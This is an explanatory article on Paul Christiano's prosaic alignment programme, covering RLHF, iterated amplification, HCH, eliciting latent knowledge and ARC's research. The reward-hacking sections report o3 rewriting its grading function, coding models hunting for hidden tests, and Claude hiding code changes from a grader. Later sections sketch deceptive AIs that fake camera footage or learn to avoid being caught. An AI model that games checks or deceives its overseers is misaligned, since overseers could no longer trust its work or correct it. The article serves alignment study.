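# Paul Christiano's prosaic alignment programme and the debate over aligning AI by iterated human feedback

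## The alignment problem and the people who disagreed about it

Prosaic alignment is research on how to align artificial intelligence built with the machine-learning methods already in use. An AI system is aligned, as the term is used here, if it tries to do what the people it works for want. Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist, named this research in a 2016 essay. Over the next few years he worked out a scheme for training AI on human judgement, with AI helping the humans to judge. One piece of that work, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard step in building chatbots, but the larger scheme did not. Researchers have argued from the start about whether any of it would still work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every task.

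### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and guesses what comes next. The weights start out random, and whenever the guess is off, an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. Programmers choose the data, the shape of the network and the measure of error, but they have to find out afterwards, if they can, how the finished network arrives at its answers.

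The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has picked up grammar, facts, programming languages and many styles of writing, but is not yet much of an assistant. A base model given a question may well produce four more questions, because questions on the internet often come in lists.

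The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers usually begin by training it to imitate examples of the behaviour they want. They then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In RLHF, the scores reflect what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a computer program scores the outputs, for instance by checking the answer to a maths problem or running tests on code. Developers alternate between this kind of training and testing until the model does roughly what they intended.

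The outline still applies. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes training its September 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in the same two steps, pretraining on large datasets and then "substantial post-training". The second step was meant to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits a written statement of values, which the company calls Claude's constitution.

### Reward, and the wrong ways to earn it

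Reinforcement learning is much older than language models. In the general set-up a program, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Then it does so again. If an episode lasts T steps, training adjusts the agent's weights θ so as to raise

J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where each r is the reward at one step and E is the average over all the episodes that an agent with those weights would produce. In practice the agent tries things, more or less at random to begin with, and the algorithm makes whatever was followed by unusually high reward more likely next time.

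The designers' intentions affect the procedure only as far as the rewards capture them. Writing such rewards is easy for chess, where a win can earn one point and a loss nothing, but hard for most of what people want done, so designers instead reward something they can measure that usually goes along with what they want.

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped to found Anthropic. It reports an experiment with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the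 same three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The algorithm worked correctly, since it found weights that made J large, and the mistake was in the reward.

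Clark and Amodei suggested several ways around the problem. An agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would finish the race. It could train on many similar games and infer the usual goal of a racing game. Or people could watch it play and rate its behaviour. Clark and Amodei thought "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have been enough to stop the circling. They acknowledged that these approaches had limits. An agent that inferred its goal from other games, for instance, might learn that driving off the road is a minor matter and apply that in a setting where it is serious.

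Ten years later, the same problem occurs in models that write code. Developers train these models by rewarding them when their code passes its tests, but passing tests is a stand-in for good code, much as hitting targets was a stand-in for racing. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example from OpenAI's model o3. Asked to solve a competitive programming problem, o3 replaced the function that judged its solution with one that reported success whatever it received. The first replacement did not run properly, so o3 debugged it, then submitted a trivial program and got a perfect score. In METR's tests before the model's release, o3 hacked the reward in only 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks.

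Later models do similar things even when they gain nothing by it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading coding models hard problems in an environment sealed so that the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them looked for it anyway. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then the database underneath that history, then the whole file system for a newer copy of the software or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and some models went much further than others. Gui's explanation is that the models picked up the habit in training environments where the answer did leak and searching for it worked. That is plausible, but observing the finished models can't show where the habit came from. Anthropic has seen similar behaviour during training. In some exercises, Claude hid code changes from the automated grader in order to pass. When Anthropic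 later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the records of such sessions and asked for a summary of the work, the model mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time.

### What "the alignment problem" meant around 2016

In 2016 people used the phrase, or near equivalents, for worries that varied widely in seriousness. The boat was among the least serious. Clark and Amodei called its behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a game, but they saw a general engineering problem behind it. Designers often cannot say exactly what they want, so they use an imperfect measure instead, and an agent that optimises that measure may do something nobody wanted.

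The largest fear was that a machine far cleverer than people would pursue the wrong goal and people would be unable to stop it. The organisation most closely identified with that fear was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and prolific writer, co-founded it in 2000 under another name and has been its best-known voice since. Its researchers worked mainly on mathematical questions, such as what it would mean for a machine to have a goal and to keep that goal while rewriting itself.

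Christiano's own definition of alignment is narrower than either worry. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, *AXRP*, he called it intent alignment, the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". By this definition, a system that tries to help but gets the answer wrong is aligned but incompetent, while a system that knows what its users want but pursues something else is misaligned, and making it more capable makes things worse. Reward hacking is related to misalignment but distinct from it, because it describes how a system got its score, whereas alignment concerns what the system is trying to do. An observer who sees only the score may not be able to tell what that is.

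Christiano told Filan that misaligned AI would threaten more than the users of a bad product because of how much work AI would be doing. He compared a misaligned AI to a bad employee, but he expected a world with ten of them for every human being, doing nearly all the work that requires thought, including the work of armies. Taking the work back would be difficult because nobody else could do it nearly as efficiently, people might not realise that anything was wrong, and the systems could resist. He thought it more likely that people would understand less and less of what was going on than that there would be a war. They would be like a rich man who keeps giving instructions and finds that nothing ever comes of them.

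### Christiano's career

Christiano studied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and took a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in learning theory, the mathematical study of what machines can learn from data and what resources they need to learn it. He finished in 2017, so he was still a graduate student when he wrote the 2016 essay. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, where he worked on RLHF. The written introduction to the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) describes him as the inventor of RLHF, but in the recording Dwarkesh Patel says he "helped invent" it, which is fairer to the several people who worked on it.

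In April 2021 Christiano announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical research. His project there to test other developers' models later became METR. In April 2024 the US Secretary of Commerce named him head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute. According to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially for capabilities relevant to national security. The government relaunched the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he stayed on as an adviser.

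In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. In September of that year he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He also wrote that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

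### Three things under one name

People who refer to Christiano's programme may mean an assumption about how AI will develop, a proposal for training it, or a technique that companies use every day. Someone can accept one and reject the others, and treating them as the same thing causes much confusion.

The assumption is that developers may reach general AI by scaling up known machine-learning methods, with no new insight into the nature of intelligence. Christiano called AI of that kind prosaic AGI (artificial general intelligence). In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) judged his earlier essay "a good description of 2026". But the assumption gives no reason to expect that such AI will behave well, and it can itself be a reason for alarm. Christiano's own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, says on its website that it expects modern methods to produce severe misalignment if developers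 scale them up far enough.

In Christiano's proposal, called amplification, a person works with many copies of an AI assistant to answer questions that neither could answer alone. Developers then train a single fast model to reproduce what the slow team does, a step called distillation, and the new model serves as the assistant in the next round. Christiano wanted one training procedure that would keep working as AI systems grew stronger.

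Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a technique in which people compare a model's outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the first model then trains to score well with the second. A company can use RLHF without having any opinion about general AI or using amplification. Most have used it because it makes a better chatbot. Laboratories today combine human ratings, written principles, automated graders and fixes made when something goes wrong. Human feedback is used throughout, but this mixture is far from the single dependable procedure that Christiano was looking for.

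The meaning of "prosaic" has broadened as well. Researchers now often use "prosaic alignment" for any hands-on work on current models, whatever its author thinks about general AI. ARC is now trying to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do, and Christiano himself uses the broader sense in *Returning to ARC* when he recommends this work as a backup plan in case "more prosaic methods break down".

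### The positions

In 2016, Christiano argued that researchers should start at once on aligning AI built with known methods, and should look for an approach that keeps working as the AI improves and puts developers who adopt it at little disadvantage. Yudkowsky and MIRI did most to develop the theory-first view that nobody can align powerful AI without first understanding how minds and goals work. Supporters of the laboratory approach expect to find and fix faults in one model after another, with AI doing a growing share of the research.

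All of them expect AI to become very powerful and think it could go badly wrong. They disagree about whether people with AI assistance can judge work that is beyond them, whether training on reward gives a system the motives its trainers intended, and how much time there will be to correct a mistake.

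## Christiano's case for working with known methods

Christiano published "Prosaic AI alignment" on his blog on 19 November 2016. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players that spring, but nothing yet resembled a modern chatbot, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was seven months away. People could easily suppose that general AI would depend on undiscovered ideas, and that existing machine learning was therefore the wrong thing to study.

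Christiano argued that general AI might well arrive without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Nobody would then know how to align it, and building it would not necessarily show them how. He concluded that researchers should make this case a priority and could start before the AI existed. In a ten-year retrospective, Morgan S (2026) calls Christiano's essay *Prosaic AI alignment* a foundational text whose outlook became standard in the field "even if people forgot the original arguments".

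### General AI without new ideas

Christiano thought a large neural network might reproduce the fast, intuitive part of human thinking. Developers might combine it with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and train the whole system with some variant of reinforcement learning. He put the chance of reaching general AI this way at more than 10 percent, which was enough for his purposes. For thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required understanding how thinking works. He guessed that even a forecaster in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way general AI might work, could reasonably have put 10 to 20 percent on the same cluster of possibilities.

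This part of the argument has held up very well. Developers reached today's models by roughly this route. The transformer was a new design, but it was a better arrangement of known parts, including attention, which was already on Christiano's list. Inventing it did not require a theory of intelligence. As Halberstadt (2026) points out in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, AI aligned only by prosaic methods has now proved the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano also expects the remaining distance to be short. He told Patel that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

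Christiano was slightly wrong about how advanced AI would be trained. He expected models to learn mostly through reinforcement learning, because he thought other methods would need new ideas to get past human level. In practice, models first learned a great deal from human writing, which turned out to matter for alignment too.

### Not knowing how to align it

Christiano illustrated what could go wrong by imagining a company run entirely by software that its owners train by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. While the software is weak, the owners benefit, since they control the hardware and the reward, and the law can deal with any abuses. As it improves, it beats human firms at making cheap widgets, but also at lobbying, extortion and manipulation. Eventually neither the owners nor the police can restrain it. The owners want it to act in their interests, but they only know how to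 train it to maximise a number they can calculate.

People could respond by refusing to let powerful systems act on their own, or by handicapping them. Christiano thought this would probably work but was far too risky. Anyone who skimped on the precautions would gain an economic advantage, and with powerful enough AI a few defectors could overtake the cautious majority.

One idea for doing better was to have an AI infer people's preferences from their behaviour and try to satisfy them. Another was to have it learn to understand ordinary language and carry out instructions. Christiano objected that neither idea was "shovel-ready". People could already write down a program that might become a superhuman learner, given enough computing power and a lot of fiddling, but nobody could do the same for either of these proposals, or even say which experiments to run first.

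That is no longer true of following instructions. Developers can now describe in plain English how a model should behave and train it to fit the description, because pretraining has taught it what the words mean. People disagree about how much this achieves. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a trend of more capable models also being better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is more pessimistic. It argues that AI systems are improving faster at making work look good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check, and that they often fail to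 mention their own cheating.

Some of this disagreement comes from looking at different behaviours. A model can follow instructions politely and still overstate what it has finished. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that modern AI systems "are not aligned with human intent". His 2016 claim that nobody could even begin looks too strong now. But developers still have no training method that they can show will work on systems much more capable than themselves, and this was what worried him most.

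### What building it would teach

A common reply to early work on AI safety was that the problem could be dealt with when it arose. Christiano answered that if general AI was going to be prosaic, researchers might already know what the problem looked like. He thought that building the AI would settle many details and supply experimental data, and that alignment researchers might then work several times more efficiently. But he did not think it would take them from having no idea how to proceed to having a solution.

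He also had an answer for people who thought the missing details made early work pointless. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends on some unknown fact about future AI, such as the general design of the network, and the likeliest possibility has probability p. Researchers can bet on that possibility now, and they will be right with probability p. So knowing the answer in advance could speed them up by a factor of at most

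1 / p

With four equally likely designs, for example, not knowing which is right makes the work at most four times slower. This bound assumes that the true design is among the candidates, which can more or less be taken for granted with prosaic AI.

This part of the essay has fared worst, though Christiano still defends much of it. He sees no conceptual gap between a model that tries to earn reward by breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a model that would try to take over the US government. He considers the second a smarter version of the first. He therefore would not bet that today's failures will inspire the fix.

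But he now also thinks the essay focused too much on inventing methods, and that he "underrated scientific understanding in 2016". He would like such understanding to make up the large majority of alignment work. Much of it concerns generalisation, meaning how a trained network behaves in situations unlike its training, which nobody could study in language models until those models existed. By building AI, researchers learned to train models on plain-language descriptions of good behaviour and gained models to experiment on, which is more than the essay led its readers to expect.

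### Why this case came first

Even if general AI turned out not to be prosaic, Christiano expected it to share many techniques with the machine learning of 2016, so work on the prosaic case would carry over. He also thought timing favoured this work. If general AI came soon, it would more likely be prosaic, and an hour of alignment research might be worth ten times more if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. Those numbers are guesses, but if prosaic AI came early and every other kind came late, a tenfold weighting would make a 10 percent chance of prosaic AI matter about as much as a 90 percent chance of another kind.

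Christiano argued that if alignment is easy, researchers should be able to solve it now and move on. This does not necessarily follow, because a problem can be hard to solve in advance and much easier once the system exists, as happened with getting machines to understand instructions.

Christiano had a better reply to MIRI, some of whose researchers thought aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible, for reasons that belong with the theory-first view. He pointed out that proving a problem can't be solved is hard because it means ruling out every solution anyone might ever think of, much like proving that nobody can break into a particular computer system. If alignment really were infeasible, he wanted strong evidence of it early, because governments and companies would have to prevent disaster by agreeing not to build such systems, and AI researchers would be unlikely to change direction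 without a very good argument.

This is a good case for doing the research, but it gives no reason to expect success, because a problem can be impossible even if nobody has proved it so. Christiano was optimistic for more general reasons. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he thought that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible, so he was inclined to think AI safety was reasonably likely to be easy. He also thought that if one thing went wrong, there were several other points at which things could still go right. Neither reason is evidence about neural networks in particular, and a solution that took a hundred years could come too late on the timetable he gave Patel.

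### What a solution had to do

Christiano's worry about defectors led him to a requirement he called competitiveness. An aligned system must cost little more than an unaligned one and perform nearly as well. If safe AI is ten times as expensive, only careful people will use it.

Researchers call the extra cost an alignment tax. Christiano expected some tax, but he hoped the extra work would grow more slowly than the work of building the AI, so that the tax would shrink in relative terms as systems grew. Others at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have been willing to accept a larger tax. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC's Eric Neyman considers a method that would double the cost of training, and calls that "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". Whether a company would agree presumably depends on what its rivals are doing.

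He also wanted methods that would keep working as the AI improved. Taylor and colleagues (2016) at MIRI agreed, and cited him on the point. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or being unable to think of some strategy. For example, a test that works only because the AI does not realise it is a test will eventually stop working, and the developers may not notice. Halberstadt sets a much lower standard than Christiano. He supports prosaic alignment today but does not expect it to transfer to superintelligence, and wants it to last only until AI can solve the problem properly.

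In another way, Christiano asked for less than MIRI. According to AI Impacts, he took MIRI's standard of success to be a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. He only wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when building it. That generation could then deal with the one after it.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

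Christiano's target was also modest, since he counted an AI as aligned as long as it tries to do what its operator wants. In 2018 he compared such an AI to a human assistant who buys apples because they think their employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned because they were trying to get what the employer wanted. Under this definition, an aligned AI might even build an unaligned AI by accident.

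Developers will make their systems more capable anyway, and that tends to fix honest mistakes, so the definition isolates the part of the problem that this progress will not fix. Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network, and inferring the answer from the training objective seems wrong. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible.

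Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent critic of Christiano's work, objected that this definition left out problems he thought just as urgent. A well-meaning AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement could not keep up, or sincerely offer them philosophical arguments that were persuasive but wrong. Under Christiano's definition, these are failures of competence rather than alignment. Christiano had originally described such problems as much less urgent. He conceded that he should not have used a definition to rank research priorities, but he still wanted to be able to discuss motives separately.

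His earlier idea of an approval-directed agent gives a better sense of what he had in mind. A conventional agent has a goal and chooses whatever actions it predicts will achieve it. An approval-directed agent considers each possible action a, and predicts how highly its overseer would rate that action after thinking about it at length. Then it takes the action with the highest expected rating:

a* = argmax E[ overseer's considered rating of a ]

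The overseer judges the action itself, so nobody has to write down a long-term goal. If designers give an agent a slightly wrong goal, the agent has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected agent would no longer pursue that goal. An approval-directed agent would resist only if it predicted that the overseer, on reflection, would approve of resisting, and overseers rarely would.

Such an agent is only as good as the overseer's judgement. If a plan has a flaw that the overseer would never spot, the rating will not reflect it. Christiano proposed amplification as a way to help the overseer.

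The idea also assumes that the agent predicts approval fairly accurately, though Christiano argued in 2017 that it need not be very accurate. He used "corrigibility" broadly, for a disposition to help people find out whether they have built the right AI, fix it if they have not, and stay informed and in control. Even if an AI's picture of what its overseer wants is rough and partly mistaken, almost any reasonable picture will include that she does not want to be deceived and wants to be able to switch the AI off. The AI would therefore tell her what it is doing and let her correct it. The corrected version would have a better picture and be more useful in finding the remaining errors. Christiano described this as a "broad basin of attraction", a wide range of starting points that lead to the same outcome, so developers would only need to get the AI roughly right to begin with.

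MIRI's researchers doubt that the basin is broad, for reasons to do with how goals work. Christiano's recent writing suggests a more practical difficulty. An AI that only cares about avoiding penalties in training may look just like a corrigible one. When developers catch it misbehaving and retrain it, they may make matters worse by teaching it to avoid getting caught, or to stop people from reasserting control. The basin argument may be right about AI that starts inside the basin, but it does not help anyone tell whether a particular system started there.

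### Proposing procedures and breaking them

Christiano was still looking for an algorithm. The research method he described in 2021, when he was at ARC, was almost entirely a search for one. He would think of a training procedure, then try to tell a plausible story in which it produced an AI that strategically deceived people and resisted correction. If he could, or if the procedure was uncompetitive, he threw it out or repaired it and began again. He wanted a procedure for which nobody could tell such a story, whatever neural networks turned out to be like.

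He worked through several rounds. The simplest procedure trains a model to predict what cameras will show if the AI takes various actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans that lead to highly rated ones. In the failure story, the model comes to understand the world better than the people do. The AI finds a plan that quietly gains influence, and uses that influence to show the cameras a fake scene more attractive than anything it could really bring about.

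A natural repair is to give the raters AI assistants, which can point out consequences that the raters missed. Amplification is one such method. In Christiano's story of how it could fail, gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, searches a vast number of possible models of the world and keeps a good one. That search is too big to break into small questions for the assistants. They may therefore be unable to discover what the model has learned about events off camera, such as what a hacked computer is doing. Developers could refuse to use the model, but then they would lose to competitors who used it.

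So he considered searching only for models of the world that people could understand, with AI help, and use to make the same predictions. His first failure story no longer worked, because it had the AI simulating physics in full detail, which is impossible when the computer running the simulation is part of what it has to simulate. But a less extreme version was still possible, in which the AI thinks in concepts simpler than people's and alien to them. Translating those concepts into human terms would make its model longer without improving its predictions.

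These stories are exotic, and critics said that real networks don't learn anything so neat. Christiano replied that a method that fails on simple kinds of thinking is unlikely to succeed on complicated ones. Working through a case on paper is also much faster than running an experiment. The bigger problem is deciding which stories are plausible. A theorist testing an ordinary algorithm can write down the exact case that breaks it, but a story about the world always leaves out details. Christiano compared his position to the early days of cryptography, when people told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only later developed precise definitions.

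Christiano put the chance of finding a procedure with no apparent failure story at 25 to 50 percent, and thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that there were no big theoretical insights to find. For that reason, he wanted experimental work to go on alongside the theoretical work.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In each of these stories the AI has information that its overseers lack. ARC presented this as a separate problem in December 2021, in a long report called "Eliciting latent knowledge". *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) illustrates it with a model that predicts camera footage to prevent bank robberies. A burglar tampers with the camera, and the model correctly predicts that the footage will look fine. Something inside the model may well represent that the footage no longer shows the bank, and the problem is how to get the model to report this.

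Training the model to answer questions is not enough. Suppose developers add a second component, a reporter, which reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the money still there?" They train it on cases where people know the answer. A reporter could do well by translating what the model knows into English, or by working out what a person watching the footage would believe and saying that. Both kinds give identical answers in training, because people get those cases right, but they differ when the burglar has fooled the camera, which is when the answer matters. ARC looked for a training method that would reliably produce the translator, but did not find one that worked in all the worst-case scenarios it devised.

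ARC then tried a different approach, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Given a precise account of why a model normally predicts that the money is safe, a program might detect when the same prediction came about for some other reason, such as a tampered camera. This would require a formal definition of what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour, and most of ARC's work since then has been on developing one.

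### Where the theory stands

In 2025 ARC gave this work a concrete benchmark. Suppose a network M takes an input x and outputs 1 if something catastrophic happens and 0 if not, so that its average output is the probability of catastrophe. The ordinary way to estimate the average is to try N random inputs, which gives an expected squared error of

Var[M(x)] / N

Sampling is useless for rare disasters, because no reasonable number of trials will include one. ARC conjectures that for any network there is a fairly short explanation of its structure that would let an algorithm do at least as well as sampling in the same time. It calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC hopes that such algorithms would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

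Neyman gives a simple case. Say a catastrophe requires three things to happen together, each with a probability of one in a million, and the explanation shows that they are independent. Then the probability is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating the three probabilities separately takes around three million samples. Finding the answer by waiting for the catastrophe would take about a billion billion.

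The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", though ARC admits it can't yet define the word. Roughly, the algorithm may never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs, an estimator based on sampling would predict that it always does. A mechanistic estimator counts only those hundred until it finds a structural reason why the network would output 1 on others. The rule exists because a deceptive model might behave well on just the inputs that people try. The explanations may be as large and as hard to understand as the network, and they aren't meant for human readers.

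The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made progress on simple cases. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) covers early tests in which methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling. The team then moved to simpler networks and more theory. By the end of 2025, ARC had an algorithm that matched sampling on networks with random weights, along with a sketch of a proof. It also had partial results for a two-layer network in which only the second layer had been trained. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

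The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is in a much weaker position with trained networks, which are the ones that matter. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer says that ARC has no non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to find a network's structure and feed it to an estimator, and that continued failure at this would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on realistic data, or on what exactly the AI should be aligned to. Anomaly detection, which connects this work to the example of the bank and the burglar, is mostly on hold, and Winer says he can't begin to explain how it would work. Christiano says that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

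The effort also occupies only one to ten full-time people, according to an estimate in *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online survey of safety research. Others have moved away from comparable ambitions. Nanda, Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to work on problems where it could measure progress.

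Christiano returned to ARC, whose work he regards as the best backup in case existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI. He puts the chance of that at 20 to 30 percent. ARC's plan requires that everything a network does has an explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He is confident of the first but gives the second less than an even chance. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will learn this within a year.

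Christiano refused in 2016 to wait for a theory of intelligence, and he is still looking for a general procedure that does not require people to understand how minds work. ARC wants an algorithm that explains whatever training produces, then uses the explanation to improve the training by penalising a model for what it would do in situations that nobody can stage in a laboratory. Christiano says the method should work even if competitive reinforcement learning always produces models that game their training, and that he would abandon it if the resources it needed grew faster than those needed for training itself.

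## Amplification and distillation: how human judgement was meant to scale

Christiano proposed to improve the overseer's judgement by letting copies of the AI help her, training a better AI on the improved judgements, and then letting that AI help her in turn. He called this iterated amplification, though others often call it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. Around 2018 it was his leading candidate for the general procedure he sought.

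### The loop

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Developers could train an AI to copy a planner's judgement, but that judgement may be poor. If they instead trained it on how real transport systems turn out, they would wait ten years for each result.

With amplification, the planner splits the question up. She asks one copy of an AI assistant which design would serve passengers better, another which would cost less, and another what could go wrong. She can split these questions again, for instance by dividing cost into construction, maintenance and disruption during the work. Then she weighs the answers, which takes value judgements, such as how much risk to accept for a cheaper line. Christiano and his co-authors hoped the assistant would learn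 those judgements from her along with the facts.

The planner and her assistants should make better decisions than she would alone, but they are slow and expensive. So developers train a new model to produce the team's answer directly from the question. The new model is fast, and the planner can use many copies of it as her next team.

Write H for the person and Xₙ for the assistant after n rounds. The loop is then:

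1. Begin with an assistant X₀, which may know nothing.
2. Take a question Q. H asks a useful subquestion and a copy of Xₙ answers it. H does this k times, seeing each answer before choosing the next subquestion.
3. H combines the k answers into an answer A to the original question.
4. After doing this for many questions, train Xₙ₊₁ to answer each Q with its A, without any subquestions.
5. Go back to step 2, with Xₙ₊₁ in place of Xₙ.

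Steps 2 and 3 are amplification and step 4 is distillation, so in short

Xₙ₊₁ = Distil( Amplify(H, Xₙ) )

At the start, the assistant's answers are useless, so the person can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. The assistant learns to copy her answers. She can then rely on it for simple questions, which lets her answer slightly harder ones, and the assistant learns to copy those answers too. The person and the assistant together always do slightly better than the assistant alone, and the assistant keeps learning to match them.

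The team does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10 percent better than one, the next model still has something to learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, so amplification may still suit a problem that people could not usefully divide among colleagues.

In this scheme, the goal of good transport policy is contained in how the person splits questions and what she does with the answers, not in a written reward. For the result to be both aligned and highly capable, three things have to be true. Splitting questions must let the team reach answers that the person could not reach alone. A team of well-meaning assistants working for a well-meaning person must remain well-meaning as a whole. And training the fast model must not give it motives that the team did not have.

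Christiano liked the scheme partly because it divided one intimidating problem into two that looked easier, amplification and distillation, although he expected nearly all the difficulty to lie in one of them. He was not especially confident about amplification, which he called "less tractable than the other research problems I've outlined" in *Capability amplification* (2019).

The method of distillation also matters a lot. Developers can train the new model to imitate the team, which should keep it close to what the team would have done. Or they can have the team score the model's answers and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. This lets the model find good answers that the team would never have thought of, but it also brings back reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but suspected that many important applications would need reinforcement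 learning.

### Humans consulting HCH

Suppose distillation worked perfectly. After one round the assistant would answer as the person does. After two, it would answer as she does with the help of assistants who think like her, and after three those assistants would have assistants of their own. Christiano had already described where this leads in *Humans Consulting HCH*, an essay he first published in January 2016. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions. It answers each one exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky suggested. As a definition,

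HCH(Q) = H's answer to Q, when H can put any question to HCH

Nobody can build this, but Christiano intended it as a precise description of what the training should approximate. He thought it was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude with much more time and help, though he said it had plenty of problems.

Readers soon found problems with the definition. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, it goes down an endless chain of copies and none of them does any work. Hugh has to answer what he can and pass on only smaller questions, much as a mathematician might ask for three lemmas that would together prove a theorem. Another reader pointed out that the definition may have more than one solution. For example, if every copy gives an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it feels compelled to repeat it, then every copy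 is doing what Hugh would do, and the definition holds. Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique when the chain of questions never ends. He said that someone would have to rule out a bad solution, and that he would not count on a training method to find the right one by itself.

The harder question is how clever HCH would be. The same reader asked about a limited version, in which each person has one day to think and can put ten questions to the level below, with ten levels in all. That comes to

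1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ ≈ 1.1 billion days

or about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that such a group might get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if its members could pass each other references to things as well as the things themselves. The reader replied that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus.

This is a good objection, because people usually get better at a subject by carrying what they learn from one day to the next, and Einstein spent years on general relativity. Nobody in the tree does that. Everything has to pass through written questions and answers between people who began that morning. Yudkowsky raised a related objection in 2018. He doubted that many limited thinkers could together reach a deep understanding unless they were in effect running a program that none of them understood. Christiano had no proof that they could,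 but he and his colleagues offered the analogy of human organisations, which often achieve much more than any of their members could, though those members have usually had years of training.

Christiano also doubted that the safest form of the scheme, in which a system predicts what a person would say after consulting it, would be competitive. Such a system can't be cleverer than the algorithm making the predictions, and his intuition in 2016 was that it would probably fall short of what that algorithm could do in other uses. He thought a version trained to earn a person's high ratings would probably avoid this shortfall, but that version invited reward hacking.

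### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* the same month, because the program's training had the same structure as his loop of amplification and distillation.

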